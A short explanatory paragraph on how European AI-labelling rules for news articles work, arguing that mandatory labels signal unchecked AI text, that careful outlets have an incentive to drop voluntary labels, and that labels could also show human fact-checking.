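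European law exempts reviewed AI articles from labelling, so a legally required label on a news article means that AI wrote it and nobody properly checked it. Readers would be right to trust such an article less. But a careful newspaper that voluntarily labels its fact-checked AI articles would look the same as a careless one, so it has a reason to stop labelling them. Labels would be more useful to readers if they also showed whether a person had checked the facts.
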